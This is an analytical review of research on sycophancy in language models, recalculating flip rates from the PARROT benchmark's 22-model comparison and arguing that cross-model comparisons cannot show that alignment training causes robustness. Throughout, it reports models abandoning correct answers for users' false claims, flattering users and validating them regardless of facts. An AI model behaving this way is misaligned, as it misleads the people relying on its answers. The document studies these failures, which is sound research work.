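# Alignment sophistication and sycophancy robustness: what comparisons across language models can and cannot show

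## The claim, and the causal question behind it

In research on large language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, defer to or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a user asks an assistant which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and the assistant correctly answers nitrogen. The user replies that they teach chemistry and the answer is oxygen. The assistant apologises and agrees, although the user has offered only a job title and a confident tone, and no evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes sycophancy as a model changing a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one.

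Sycophancy robustness is how well a model keeps a correct answer or sound judgement under social pressure, relative to a stated test. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it, since credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a bare assertion is sometimes true. A model that changes its answer because of a good argument is therefore not being sycophantic, and never changing an answer, even for a good argument, is a different defect.

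On some tests, newer assistants do far better than older and smaller ones. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli (2025) added a confident false claim to multiple-choice questions and found that GPT-5 gave the asserted answer on 4% of them, against 80% for GPT-4 and 94% for the small open model Qwen 2.5-1.5B. This percentage, the follow rate, counts all questions, regardless of what the model answered before the claim was added. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a similar drop between ChatGPT-3.5 and models such as GPT-4o-mini, all now old, and attributes it to developers' explicit efforts to reduce sycophancy. Neutral answers rose markedly at the same time, so some of the drop may come from models avoiding a position.

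Çelebi and colleagues describe a correlation between robustness and "alignment sophistication", a loosely defined term for how much alignment training (training towards intended behaviour) a model has had, or how good that training was. They add that their work "cannot establish causal mechanisms", so it cannot show whether models became robust because developers got better at alignment training.

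Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note that sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences, the stage meant to reduce misalignment, and that it tends to rise with model size. They describe the evidence for this amplification as mostly observational. Alignment training might therefore reduce sycophancy or increase it, and comparing finished models cannot settle which it does, or in which cases.

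### How an assistant comes about

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text across a very large collection of it. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no training to act as an assistant. Post-training is everything that follows and turns the base model into one. In the open model families OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, set out, post-training has three stages:

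- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts and answers.
- Preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, or on a reward learned from such pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better answer, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the assistant then learns to score well on that reward without drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on the pairs without a separate reward model.
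- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a mathematics problem.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in this sequence, and the instruct model is the assistant the developer releases at the end. The recipe is the full set of data, methods and settings used in post-training. Recipes differ in ways that aren't visible from the names of their stages. For example, in about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, one answer is labeled "better" only because a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote it and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the other, not because anyone judged it better.

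### Changing the prompt and changing the training

In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2020) define a causal effect by comparing two outcomes for the same individual, one with an action and one without it. They call these counterfactual outcomes because at least one never happens. If a patient receives a heart transplant and dies five days later, whether the transplant killed him depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

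With a language model and a prompt, one can very nearly measure a causal effect on an individual. The textbook allows this in crossover experiments, which give the same individual both treatments in turn, if the first treatment has no lasting effect, the treatment effect is the same on both occasions, and the outcome without treatment is also the same on both occasions. People seldom meet these conditions, but a model with fixed weights meets them rather well because a fresh conversation carries nothing over from the last one. Çelebi and colleagues put each question to each model once plainly and once with the false claim, under identical settings. The difference between the two answers is the effect of the claim on that model. This comparison, a prompt contrast, supports a causal conclusion unless the provider changes the model between the two runs without notice.

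However, it supports a conclusion about the added sentence as a whole. When Shapira and colleagues attributed the same false claim to someone other than the user, models still followed it, and they followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than the user. A prompt contrast therefore partly measures a general tendency to use whatever the prompt contains, rather than deference to a person.

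A training contrast concerns a different action. The counterfactual question is how often this same model would flip had one part of its recipe been different, where the flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons under pressure for the asserted wrong one. Write F(*b*, *r*) for the flip rate of the model that results from applying recipe *r* to base model *b*. Comparing a new assistant with an old one gives F(new, new) − F(old, old), and a little algebra splits this difference in two:

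F(new, new) − F(old, old) = [F(new, new) − F(new, old)] + [F(new, old) − F(old, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new recipe on the new base model. The second is the difference that would remain if both base models had gone through the old recipe, which is due to pretraining, size and any other differences between the base models. Both brackets contain F(new, old). For GPT-4 and GPT-5, nobody outside OpenAI can measure that term, because it requires applying GPT-4's post-training to GPT-5's base model.

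The 76-point gap in follow rates between GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be split the same way. If the missing hybrid had a follow rate of 80%, the recipe would account for all 76 points, but if its rate were 10%, the recipe would account for 6 and the base model for 70. The published numbers fit both cases equally well.

Randomization is the usual way to deal with a missing counterfactual. Hernán and Robins invent a population of 20 people for whom we know what would happen both with and without a transplant. Ten would die if everyone received one and 10 if nobody did, so on average the transplant has no effect. But it looks harmful when we compare the people who receive it, of whom 7 of 13 die, with those who do not, of whom 3 of 7 die. This is because the transplant went more often to people already in critical condition, who made up 69% of the treated and 43% of the untreated. If a coin flip had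 decided who was treated, the two groups would have been alike apart from chance, and the difference in deaths would have estimated the effect. Developers chose which base models received which recipes rather than assigning them at random, and they tend to give their newest recipe to their newest base model.

"Alignment sophistication" is also too vague to be a treatment, and randomization alone would not fix that. A causal question has to name a specific ingredient of training. Hernán and Robins make the same complaint about "the effect of obesity". A man can gain 20 kilograms by eating more or by exercising less, with different consequences for his heart, so the weight gain has no single effect. Preference training has the same problem. Blank and colleagues took one SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3, which gave up about 12% of its correct answers when a user objected, and trained it with DPO on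 pairs of answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The rate rose to 35% when the larger model's answers were marked as better and fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed. The reversed labels also teach the model to imitate the weaker writer, so they are not a practical remedy. Both versions had the same amount of preference training, and neither has an obvious place on a scale from less to more sophisticated. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that, on one test of agreement with users' opinions, the training stage that raised sycophancy most was different in each of three open model families.

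### How else the correlation could arise

Suppose that, across many models, higher scores on an agreed measure of alignment training did go with lower flip rates. The training might be the cause, since it may include examples in which the assistant politely keeps a correct answer, and the model may learn to do the same. Hernán and Robins list other possible explanations for an association between two quantities, and most of them apply here. Reverse causation is the easiest to set aside, because a model is trained before it is tested.

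The most familiar worry is a confound, a factor that influences both of two correlated quantities and so can produce the correlation by itself. A developer with a large budget can afford both a better base model and more elaborate post-training. If the better base model puts a higher probability on the correct answers, it will abandon them less often when contradicted. Models with more elaborate post-training will then be more robust even if the post-training contributes nothing. Shapira and colleagues say this may apply to their own comparison, since a model that puts a higher probability on its own answer may move less under any contradiction, whoever makes it.

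In their figures for two recent models from one developer, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion on 21% of questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of these questions the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good corrections. The difference between the two models is not specific to pleasing users, although the first pair of rates alone would suggest a large difference in sycophancy.

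Selection is easier to overlook. It creates a correlation when both quantities affect which cases enter the comparison. For example, a developer might release its heavily trained models only if they pass an internal sycophancy test, but release its lightly trained ones regardless. Every heavily trained model that outsiders can test would then be robust, even if the heavy training had no effect, because the developer didn't release the ones that failed. Other release rules would hide a real benefit, and outsiders rarely know which rule a developer used.

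Measurement error can also produce a correlation when the same error enters both quantities. In medical research, this happens when a patient reports both drug history and symptoms in one interview and poor memory distorts both. The problem is cruder for language models because few people outside a developer can measure how sophisticated its training was, and it is natural to judge that from how well the model behaves. Using robustness as evidence of sophisticated training guarantees a correlation between the two. Çelebi and colleagues make this kind of inference when they read lower follow rates in some Gemini models as evidence of targeted mitigation.

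The remaining possible explanation is chance. With 1,302 questions, a follow rate of 80% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance variation in the questions cannot explain a 76-point gap. Chance differences among the models are harder to rule out, because a general claim about training depends on how many independently trained models support it. The 22 models come from six developers, and models from one developer tend to share data and methods, so they amount to fewer than 22 independent cases.

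### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Çelebi and colleagues concede that they cannot establish causal mechanisms, then ask which training interventions reduce sycophancy and how models represent authority internally. These are separate questions, although the word "mechanism" covers both.

In one sense, the mechanism is the part of training that produces the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues give this kind of account of RLHF, in which annotators favour agreeable answers, the reward model learns that bias, and the trained assistant amplifies it. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a base model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and every endorsement earns more reward than every correction by a fixed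 gap of 1/β, the odds of endorsement rise from 0.25 to 0.68 and the rate rises from 20% to about 40%. If the reward favoured corrections by the same amount, the rate would fall to about 8%. With the original bias towards endorsement, a base model that endorsed the claim only 1% of the time would rise to just 2.7%, so the same biased reward raises the rate much less when the base model already corrects the claim almost every time.

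In the other sense, the mechanism is the computation inside the finished model that produces the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues looked for this kind of mechanism in the work on in-context updating. They identified a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The intervention shows that these weights have a causal effect on sycophancy, but not which stage of training gave them that role. The label reversal in OLMo 3 shows that the direction of the preference labels matters a great deal, but it doesn't identify the weights that changed to produce the effect.

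## The 22-model comparison, recalculated

Çelebi and colleagues took 1,302 questions on 13 subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. PARROT's neutral prompt gives the question and four options and asks for an explanation and a final answer. The second prompt adds a sentence in which the user claims expertise and confidently endorses a wrong option. In medicine, for example, the user claims to be an experienced physician, and in law a practising attorney. A random generator with a fixed seed picks the wrong option, so every model receives the same false claim about the same question. Both runs use a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's output.

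The two answers together put each question into one of eight categories, which the table below lists with the counts for three models.

| Category | First answer | Answer after the claim | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust correct | correct | correct | 238 | 756 | 1,191 |
| Sycophantic compliance | correct | the asserted one | 698 | 57 | 7 |
| Eroded correctness | correct | another wrong one | 3 | 30 | 3 |
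| Reinforced error | the asserted one | the asserted one | 125 | 135 | 35 |
| Convergent error | another wrong one | the asserted one | 222 | 48 | 5 |
| Stubborn error | another wrong one | unchanged | 15 | 91 | 45 |
| Confused drift | wrong | a different wrong one, not asserted | 0 | 146 | 2 |
| Self-correction | wrong | correct | 1 | 39 | 14 |

The follow rate is the share of all 1,302 questions that fall into the three categories ending in the asserted answer. For GPT-4, this is (698 + 125 + 222) / 1,302, or 80.3%.

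All the user claims in PARROT are false, so a model that ignored them would score very well. *SycoBench-600* (2026), another multiple-choice benchmark, also tests whether models accept correct suggestions. Çelebi and colleagues acknowledge other limits: multiple-choice questions may not reflect how models behave in open conversation, a single sentence is milder than sustained or emotional pressure, and the questions are in English and cover Western academic knowledge.

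### The results, and the credit given to alignment training

The mean follow rate across the 22 models is 38%. The claim cut GPT-4's accuracy from 72% to 18% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 89% to 83%. GPT-5's accuracy rose slightly, from 92.2% to 92.5%, which Çelebi and colleagues call "consistent with training that hardens answers under pressure". GPT-5 corrected 14 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of four questions.

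For models whose providers expose token probabilities, PARROT also measures confidence. GPT-4's average probability for the correct option fell by 0.51 and its probability for the asserted option rose by 0.69, while GPT-4.1's moved by only 0.01 and 0.02. These shifts are hard to compare across the whole table because the benchmark first rescales each model's scores by a factor τ, which ranges from 1 to 5 depending on the model. The probability of an option with score *m* is e^(*m*/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all options. If two options are in contention and their scores differ by 5, the better one gets a probability of 99% when τ is 1 but only 73% when τ is 5. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 have similar values of τ (2.0 and 2.5), so rescaling cannot explain the contrast between them.

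Follow rates also differ by subject within a single model. GPT-4 followed 43% of the false claims in elementary mathematics and 98% in "global facts", while GPT-5 followed 0% and 9% respectively. A model's training is the same for every subject, so this variation must come from the questions or the wording of the claims. The strength of the claimed credentials doesn't explain the extremes, because the user in "global facts" claims only to have researched the topic extensively, while in most other subjects the user claims to be a professional. The paper describes follow rates above 85% in five subjects as averages over all models, but the overall mean is 38%, so they look more like GPT-4's rates alone.

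The version that Çelebi and colleagues published at the MLSys conference in 2026 adds a small open-ended test. Three models wrote their own answers to 100 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. GPT-4 adopted the false claim on 63% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 27% and GPT-5 on 14%. The order is the same as in the multiple-choice test, so the main result does not depend entirely on the format. But the models that adopted the false claim less often were also more accurate before they saw it, with GPT-4 at 18%, GPT-4.1 at 45% and GPT-5 at 58%.

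The paper is inconsistent about what causes these differences. It says it cannot establish causal mechanisms, but it attributes the newest models' low follow rates to "measurable advances in alignment that specifically target sycophancy". It suggests that these advances came from curated datasets, constitutional-style training (which trains a model on written principles) and optimization for several goals at once. It attributes Qwen 2.5-1.5B's result to too little robustness training as well as low capability. It then warns in its conclusion that RLHF-style alignment can reward sycophancy. The MLSys version keeps both the caveat about causation and the passages that credit alignment. It also adds a comparison of two small Qwen3.5 models before and after post-training, which addresses the causal question much more directly than the 22-model table does.

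The 22-model comparison does not measure alignment sophistication. Its tables report accuracy, follow rates, confidence shifts and category counts, but not how much alignment training each model had or what kind. Çelebi and colleagues therefore give no coefficient for the correlation they describe, and nobody could calculate one from their data. Readers can use the tables to calculate a different correlation, between robustness and baseline accuracy, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly before it is given the false claim.

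### Baseline accuracy and flip rates

Across the 22 models, baseline accuracy correlates with follow rate at *r* = −0.84, so a straight line through the points accounts for about 71% of the variance in follow rates. The line predicts a follow rate of 3.6% for GPT-5, which is the rate Çelebi and colleagues observed. GPT-5 follows false claims about as rarely as its accuracy alone predicts, so its low follow rate is not separate evidence of better alignment training. GPT-4 is the main exception, with a predicted rate of 38% and an actual rate of 80%. Without GPT-4, the correlation strengthens to −0.90.

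Part of this correlation is built into the follow rate. A model that ignores the user's claim and answers 65% of the questions correctly would pick one of three wrong options on the other 35%. The random generator asserts that same option a third of the time, so the model would still have a follow rate of about 12%. At 92% accuracy, its follow rate would be under 3%.

The counts of reinforced errors are close to what such coincidences would produce. GPT-4o-mini was initially wrong on 459 questions, which would give 153 coincidences, and it has 135 reinforced errors. GPT-5 has 35 against an expected 34, and even GPT-4, which readily yields to users, has 125 against 121. Reinforced errors make up 135 of GPT-4o-mini's 240 follows and 35 of GPT-5's 47. In these cases the model's answer was the same before the user wrote anything, although Çelebi and colleagues describe the model as one that "doubles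 down".

The flip rate avoids this problem because it counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. The paper doesn't report it, but one can calculate it from the published counts by dividing the sycophantic compliance count by the total for the three categories that start with a correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini, that is 57 / (756 + 57 + 30), or 6.8%. The next table gives the published baseline accuracies and follow rates, along with the calculated flip rates.

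| Model | Developer | Baseline accuracy | Follow rate | Flip rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 92.2% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 90.3% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 78.0% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | xAI | 91.1% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 89.4% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 65.1% | 18.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 76.0% | 16.1% | 6.8% |
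| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 85.3% | 17.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Google | 74.2% | 23.1% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 79.3% | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning | xAI | 73.5% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Alibaba | 67.0% | 35.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3-27B | Google | 68.1% | 40.2% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek | 80.6% | 44.0% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-12B | Google | 62.3% | 51.5% | 37.9% |
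| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 70.4% | 50.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | OpenAI | 62.0% | 55.9% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI | 56.8% | 60.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Alibaba | 62.2% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 3-4B | Google | 48.1% | 78.9% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 72.1% | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Alibaba | 44.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

Some models change rank when compared by flip rate instead of follow rate. By follow rate, GPT-4o-mini (18%) looks clearly more sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (11%) and slightly more so than Gemini 2.5 Flash (17%). But its flip rate of 6.8% is within sampling error of Claude's 6.3% and only about half of Gemini's 12.3%. The overall pattern still holds. Baseline accuracy correlates with flip rate at −0.80, or −0.86 without GPT-4, so the coincidences explain only a small part of the original correlation.

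A model that flips to the suggested answer may not be deferring. On 30 questions, GPT-4o-mini moved from the correct answer to a wrong option that nobody had suggested. Each question has two such options, so if this instability affects all wrong options equally, it would also account for about 15 of the model's 57 apparent flips. The same estimate for GPT-4 is one or two flips out of 698. Small differences between the most robust models therefore mean little, but instability is too small to explain the large gaps in the table.

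The counts also show that the same model adopts the asserted answer more often on questions it first got wrong. GPT-4o-mini did so 15% of the time when its first answer was wrong and differed from the asserted one, against 7% when its first answer was correct. The rates are 23% and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 93% and 74% for GPT-4. This agrees with the paper's suggestion that models conform more where they are less certain, and it holds within a single model, whose training is fixed. Uncertainty is not the whole explanation, though, since GPT-4 gave up most of its correct answers too.

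Some of the published figures are wrong. One column of the main table is supposed to give the share of answers that were correct both times, but it is actually 100% minus the follow rate. It lists 82% for GPT-4o-mini, which answered only 65% of the questions correctly the first time. The model's count of 756 answers correct both times gives 58%. Its category counts also imply that it changed its answer on 25% of questions, but another table lists 14%. The numbers behind the flip rates are more reliable. The counts reproduce every follow rate, and they reproduce the baseline accuracies to within about a percentage point for every model except Qwen 2.5-14B, where the gap is 2.6 points and would change the flip rate by about one point.

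If the 22 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.84 would run from −0.93 to −0.65. The true uncertainty is larger, since OpenAI and Google alone account for 15 of the 22 models. (The seven providers that the paper mentions are the services through which its authors reached the models, not the six developers.)

### Contrasts within the table

Accuracy leaves much of the difference in flip rates unexplained. Qwen 2.5-7B, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3-12B and GPT-4o-mini all have baseline accuracies between 62% and 65%, but their flip rates are 59%, 43%, 38% and 7%. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite differ by two points in accuracy and 61 points in flip rate. Something other than the ability to answer the questions must separate these models. Better alignment training is a reasonable candidate, but it would have to be a kind that does not simply improve with each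 release.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano on the same day, but the two models differ widely in robustness. GPT-4.1 follows 10% of the false claims and nano 56%, and the flip rates are 3% and 43%. Nano is the smaller and weaker model, and its follow rate is almost exactly what we would predict from its accuracy. But its post-training may also differ, and *OpenAI Replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 Family Plus o3 and o4-mini* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, training data or training methods. We therefore cannot tell from this pair whether size or training made the difference.

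The comparison between GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini is harder to reconcile with the idea that newer models are better aligned and therefore more robust. GPT-4.1-nano is newer, but it abandons its correct answers six times as often as GPT-4o-mini, even though the two are about equally capable on this kind of question. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives MMLU scores of 80.1% for GPT-4.1-nano and 82.0% for GPT-4o-mini, and their baseline accuracies in PARROT are 62% and 65%. Both models score lower in PARROT, which uses only 13 subjects and its own answer format, so baseline accuracy also depends on how the test is set up.

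Google's models show a similar reversal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a flip rate of 39%, against 13% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The larger Flash model's follow rate fell from 21% to 17%, which Çelebi and colleagues cite among their evidence of targeted mitigation. Its flip rate, however, fell only from 13.4% to 12.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the drop in follow rate comes from questions that the older model got wrong before any pressure.

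Within a single generation, larger models are more robust. The flip rate falls from 70% to 38% to 29% as Gemma 3 grows from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters, and from 92% to 59% to 24% across the three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Post-training was plausibly much the same at every size, though the benchmark has no information about this. If so, a large part of the variation in the table has nothing to do with alignment sophistication.

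The two Grok entries come closest to a controlled comparison. Grok 4 Fast follows 8% of the false claims when it reasons at length before answering and 33% when it does not, with flip rates of 4% and 23%. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025), both modes run on the same weights and a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) selects between them, so a difference in alignment training cannot explain the 25-point gap in follow rates. Çelebi and colleagues instead treat the non-reasoning entry as an efficiency-focused variant and take it as a sign that robustness techniques carry over within a family. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also reason before answering, so three of the four lowest follow rates in the table belong to models that do. Some apparent progress in alignment may therefore be the effect of reasoning on accuracy and on how models handle false claims.

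The size of the gap between Grok with and without reasoning depends on the test. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that when a user hesitantly suggests a wrong answer, accuracy falls by a relative 10% with reasoning and 13% without. The same measure calculated from PARROT's accuracies gives 4% and 23%. These results need not contradict each other, because the tests use different questions and xAI's user is "really not sure", while PARROT's is a confident expert. Still, taken alone, xAI's numbers suggest that reasoning hardly matters for sycophancy, while PARROT's suggest that it matters a great deal.

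## Choosing what to measure

How much reasoning helps Grok depends on the test, as do many other comparisons between models, because researchers use the word sycophancy for quite different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with a false factual claim, 30 covered open agreement with an opinion, and 12 covered open praise of the user. Only one looked at quieter deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard of feedback. The paper also surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94% called sycophancy a significant problem. These researchers agreed much less about which behaviours count as sycophancy. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

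Researchers comparing models have to decide what the user puts pressure on, when the pressure starts, how long it lasts and how to score the reply.

### Facts, opinions and advice

Factual questions are the easiest to score because there is an answer key. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three models mathematics and medical questions and then rebutted their answers. The rebuttals came in four strengths: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. Each stronger rebuttal also included the weaker ones. A change from right to wrong is called regressive, and a change from wrong to right is called progressive. The headline sycophancy rate of 58% combines progressive changes (43.5% of cases) with regressive ones (14.7%), so about three quarters of it consists of wrong answers that became right. The labels are easy to mix up. A review by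 Ye and colleagues describes progressive sycophancy as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal, which fits the regressive kind instead.

A factual test misses any deference that leaves the answer unchanged, such as flattery added to a correct solution. A model's knowledge also affects its score, as the PARROT results show.

Opinion tests don't need an answer key. Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models to write items in which a user describes themselves, for example as a political liberal or conservative, and then asks a question with fixed answers. The score is the share of answers that match the user's presumed view. With two options and equal numbers of users on each side, a model that ignores the description will match half the time, so the neutral score is 50%. These items show whether the user's identity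 changes the answer, but not which answer is better.

Sycophancy is even harder to measure in personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) examines how replies to real requests for advice protect the user's self-image. It looks for validation, where the reply reassures or sympathises with the user; indirectness, where the reply hedges instead of giving guidance; and framing, where the reply accepts the assumptions in the question. For example, if a user who was almost hit by a car asks how to become more fearless, a reply that only gives tips accepts the framing, while one that points out that fear is protective challenges it. A separate moral test presents the same conflict from both sides and checks whether the model tells each party that they are in the right.

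Sympathy is often appropriate, and the validation score only records whether it is present. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested the validation scorer on 50 pairs of replies that shared a warm opening but differed in their conclusion. One reply reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. The scorer flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. The framing scorer did better on these pairs, flagging 10% of sound replies and 88% of flattering ones, but when the researchers varied the style of delivery, it flagged 70% to 96% of sound replies and 96% of flattering ones. These results come from the makers of a rival benchmark and concern single replies, whereas *ELEPHANT* compares a model's rates with those of people answering the same requests, which allows for some ordinary sympathy. Even so, a high validation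 score alone is poor evidence that a model's conclusions favour the user over the facts.

### Before the answer or after it

PARROT puts the false claim in the same message as the question. This takes little compute and gives every model identical wording, but it doesn't test whether a model will abandon a position it has already taken in the conversation.

The alternative is to let the model answer first and then object to its answer. This is closer to what people mean by caving in, but the objection now has to fit the answer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a language model writes each rebuttal after seeing the first answer. It argues for an invented but plausible wrong answer if the first answer was right, and for the true answer if the first was wrong, with fabricated support in both cases. Models that give different first answers therefore face different arguments, some more persuasive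 than others. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) builds its objections from pairs of conflicting answers that models had already given to multiple-choice questions. This makes the objections realistic, but it limits the test to questions on which models gave conflicting answers, where they are probably easier to sway.

The timing of a rebuttal affects how much sycophancy a study measures. In *SycEval*, rebuttals placed before the model had answered produced significantly more sycophancy than rebuttals that came after. On the mathematics questions, the rate of regressive changes was 8.1% with early rebuttals and 3.5% with later ones. A study that placed the rebuttal before the answer for one model and after it for another would find a difference even if the models were equally robust.

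### One exchange or a long conversation

A model may keep its position after one objection but abandon it after the fifth. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, which has 500 prompts with five turns each, covering debates, unethical stereotypes and questions with false presuppositions. The benchmark records how many turns pass before the model first abandons its stance (Turn of Flip) and how often it changes sides (Number of Flips). In the debates, the user repeats the same generic disagreement every round, which keeps the pressure equal across models but is not how most people argue.

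In *SPINE* (2026), by contrast, each challenge responds to the model's previous reply, for up to 25 turns. Pulipaka and colleagues also use an adaptive simulated user, for five messages and five replies. They found that 94% of the sycophantic failures they located came after the first reply, so a single-turn version of their test would have missed most of them. However, adaptive challenges give each model a different conversation, and repeating the whole procedure moved a model's failure rate by three to five percentage points.

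Data from real use show a similar pattern. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. But users choose when to push back, and they may do so more on topics where models are sycophantic anyway.

### Answer letters, fixed replies and graded text

Anyone can check a multiple-choice answer, but free text needs a grader, which is now almost always another language model. The choice of grader can affect the result more than the choice of model under test. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the *SycEval* procedure on 400 questions, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model under test. GPT-4o, the grader in the original study, counted 93 exchanges as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers and counted 40. Only 29 exchanges counted as sycophantic under both graders. Changing the grader therefore moved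 the rate by 13 percentage points, whereas the three models in the original study differed by at most six.

At least 11 of the better grader's 40 flags were wrong, because the model had kept a correct answer but worded it differently from the reference. Seven of these replies made a small concession before rebutting the user, so models that usually concede a little first may score worse than equally firm models that don't. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem with *ELEPHANT*-style graders, which sometimes counted sympathy for a third person in the story as validation of the user. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaced *ELEPHANT*'s grader with a vote among three models and left out the moral test, so its scores are not interchangeable with the published ones, although both have the same name.

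Fixing the replies in advance removes the need for graders. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between a principled and a sycophantic reply to each of 420 prompts, mostly about personal and social matters. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to each of two prepared replies, and counted the item as sycophantic if the agreeable reply scored higher. This method works even in languages that a model writes badly. The sycophancy rate was 11 to 36 points higher in the languages with the least training data than in those with the most. But a model may prefer one reply for its style or because the other is an awkward translation, and it might never write either of them.

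Another choice is how finely to grade replies. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview grade 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models on five-point scales. A two-category verdict on whether the model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variance in sycophancy scores. Keough attributes the gap to pass/fail grading, but the verdict is derived from the refusal scale, and no function of that full scale explains more than 35%. Most of the gap therefore arises because refusing is different from not flattering (a request for praise, for example, contains nothing to refuse), and little of it comes from using two categories instead of five. The evidence is also weaker because the judge was one of the eight tested models, and the five people who checked its grades were Keough, three family members and one other person.

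### How the ranking changes

According to Ye and colleagues, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on *SycEval* and the least on *ELEPHANT*. Part of this reversal may be weaker than it looks. The *SycEval* rates were 62% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 57% for ChatGPT-4o, and they include "progressive" changes, in which the model switches from a wrong answer to a right one. A model could therefore rank better by refusing good corrections.

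GPT-5 is a clearer case. OpenAI said it had changed the model to reduce sycophancy, and the model's low follow rate in PARROT fits that. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and o3 also did best on Spiral-Bench, a set of 30 simulated conversations with an impressionable user. They scored over 86 points, compared with 22 for one DeepSeek model. Yet Ye and colleagues describe GPT-5 as still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. These findings are compatible if OpenAI trained the model to resist false claims and delusions but changed little about how it gives advice.

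Trends across versions and sizes can also reverse from one test to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower follow rate than Gemini 2.0 Flash in PARROT, but on Keough's prompts, which include demands for praise and for approval of past misdeeds, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for the older model to 1.71 for the newer one. Larger Gemma and Qwen models were more robust in PARROT, while Pandey and colleagues report that bias grew with scale across their 12 models, though these come from different developers and so differ in more than size. The same model can also behave differently in different settings. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a short description of the user, which made them more willing to challenge the user's assumptions when giving advice but more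 open to the user's position in a debate.

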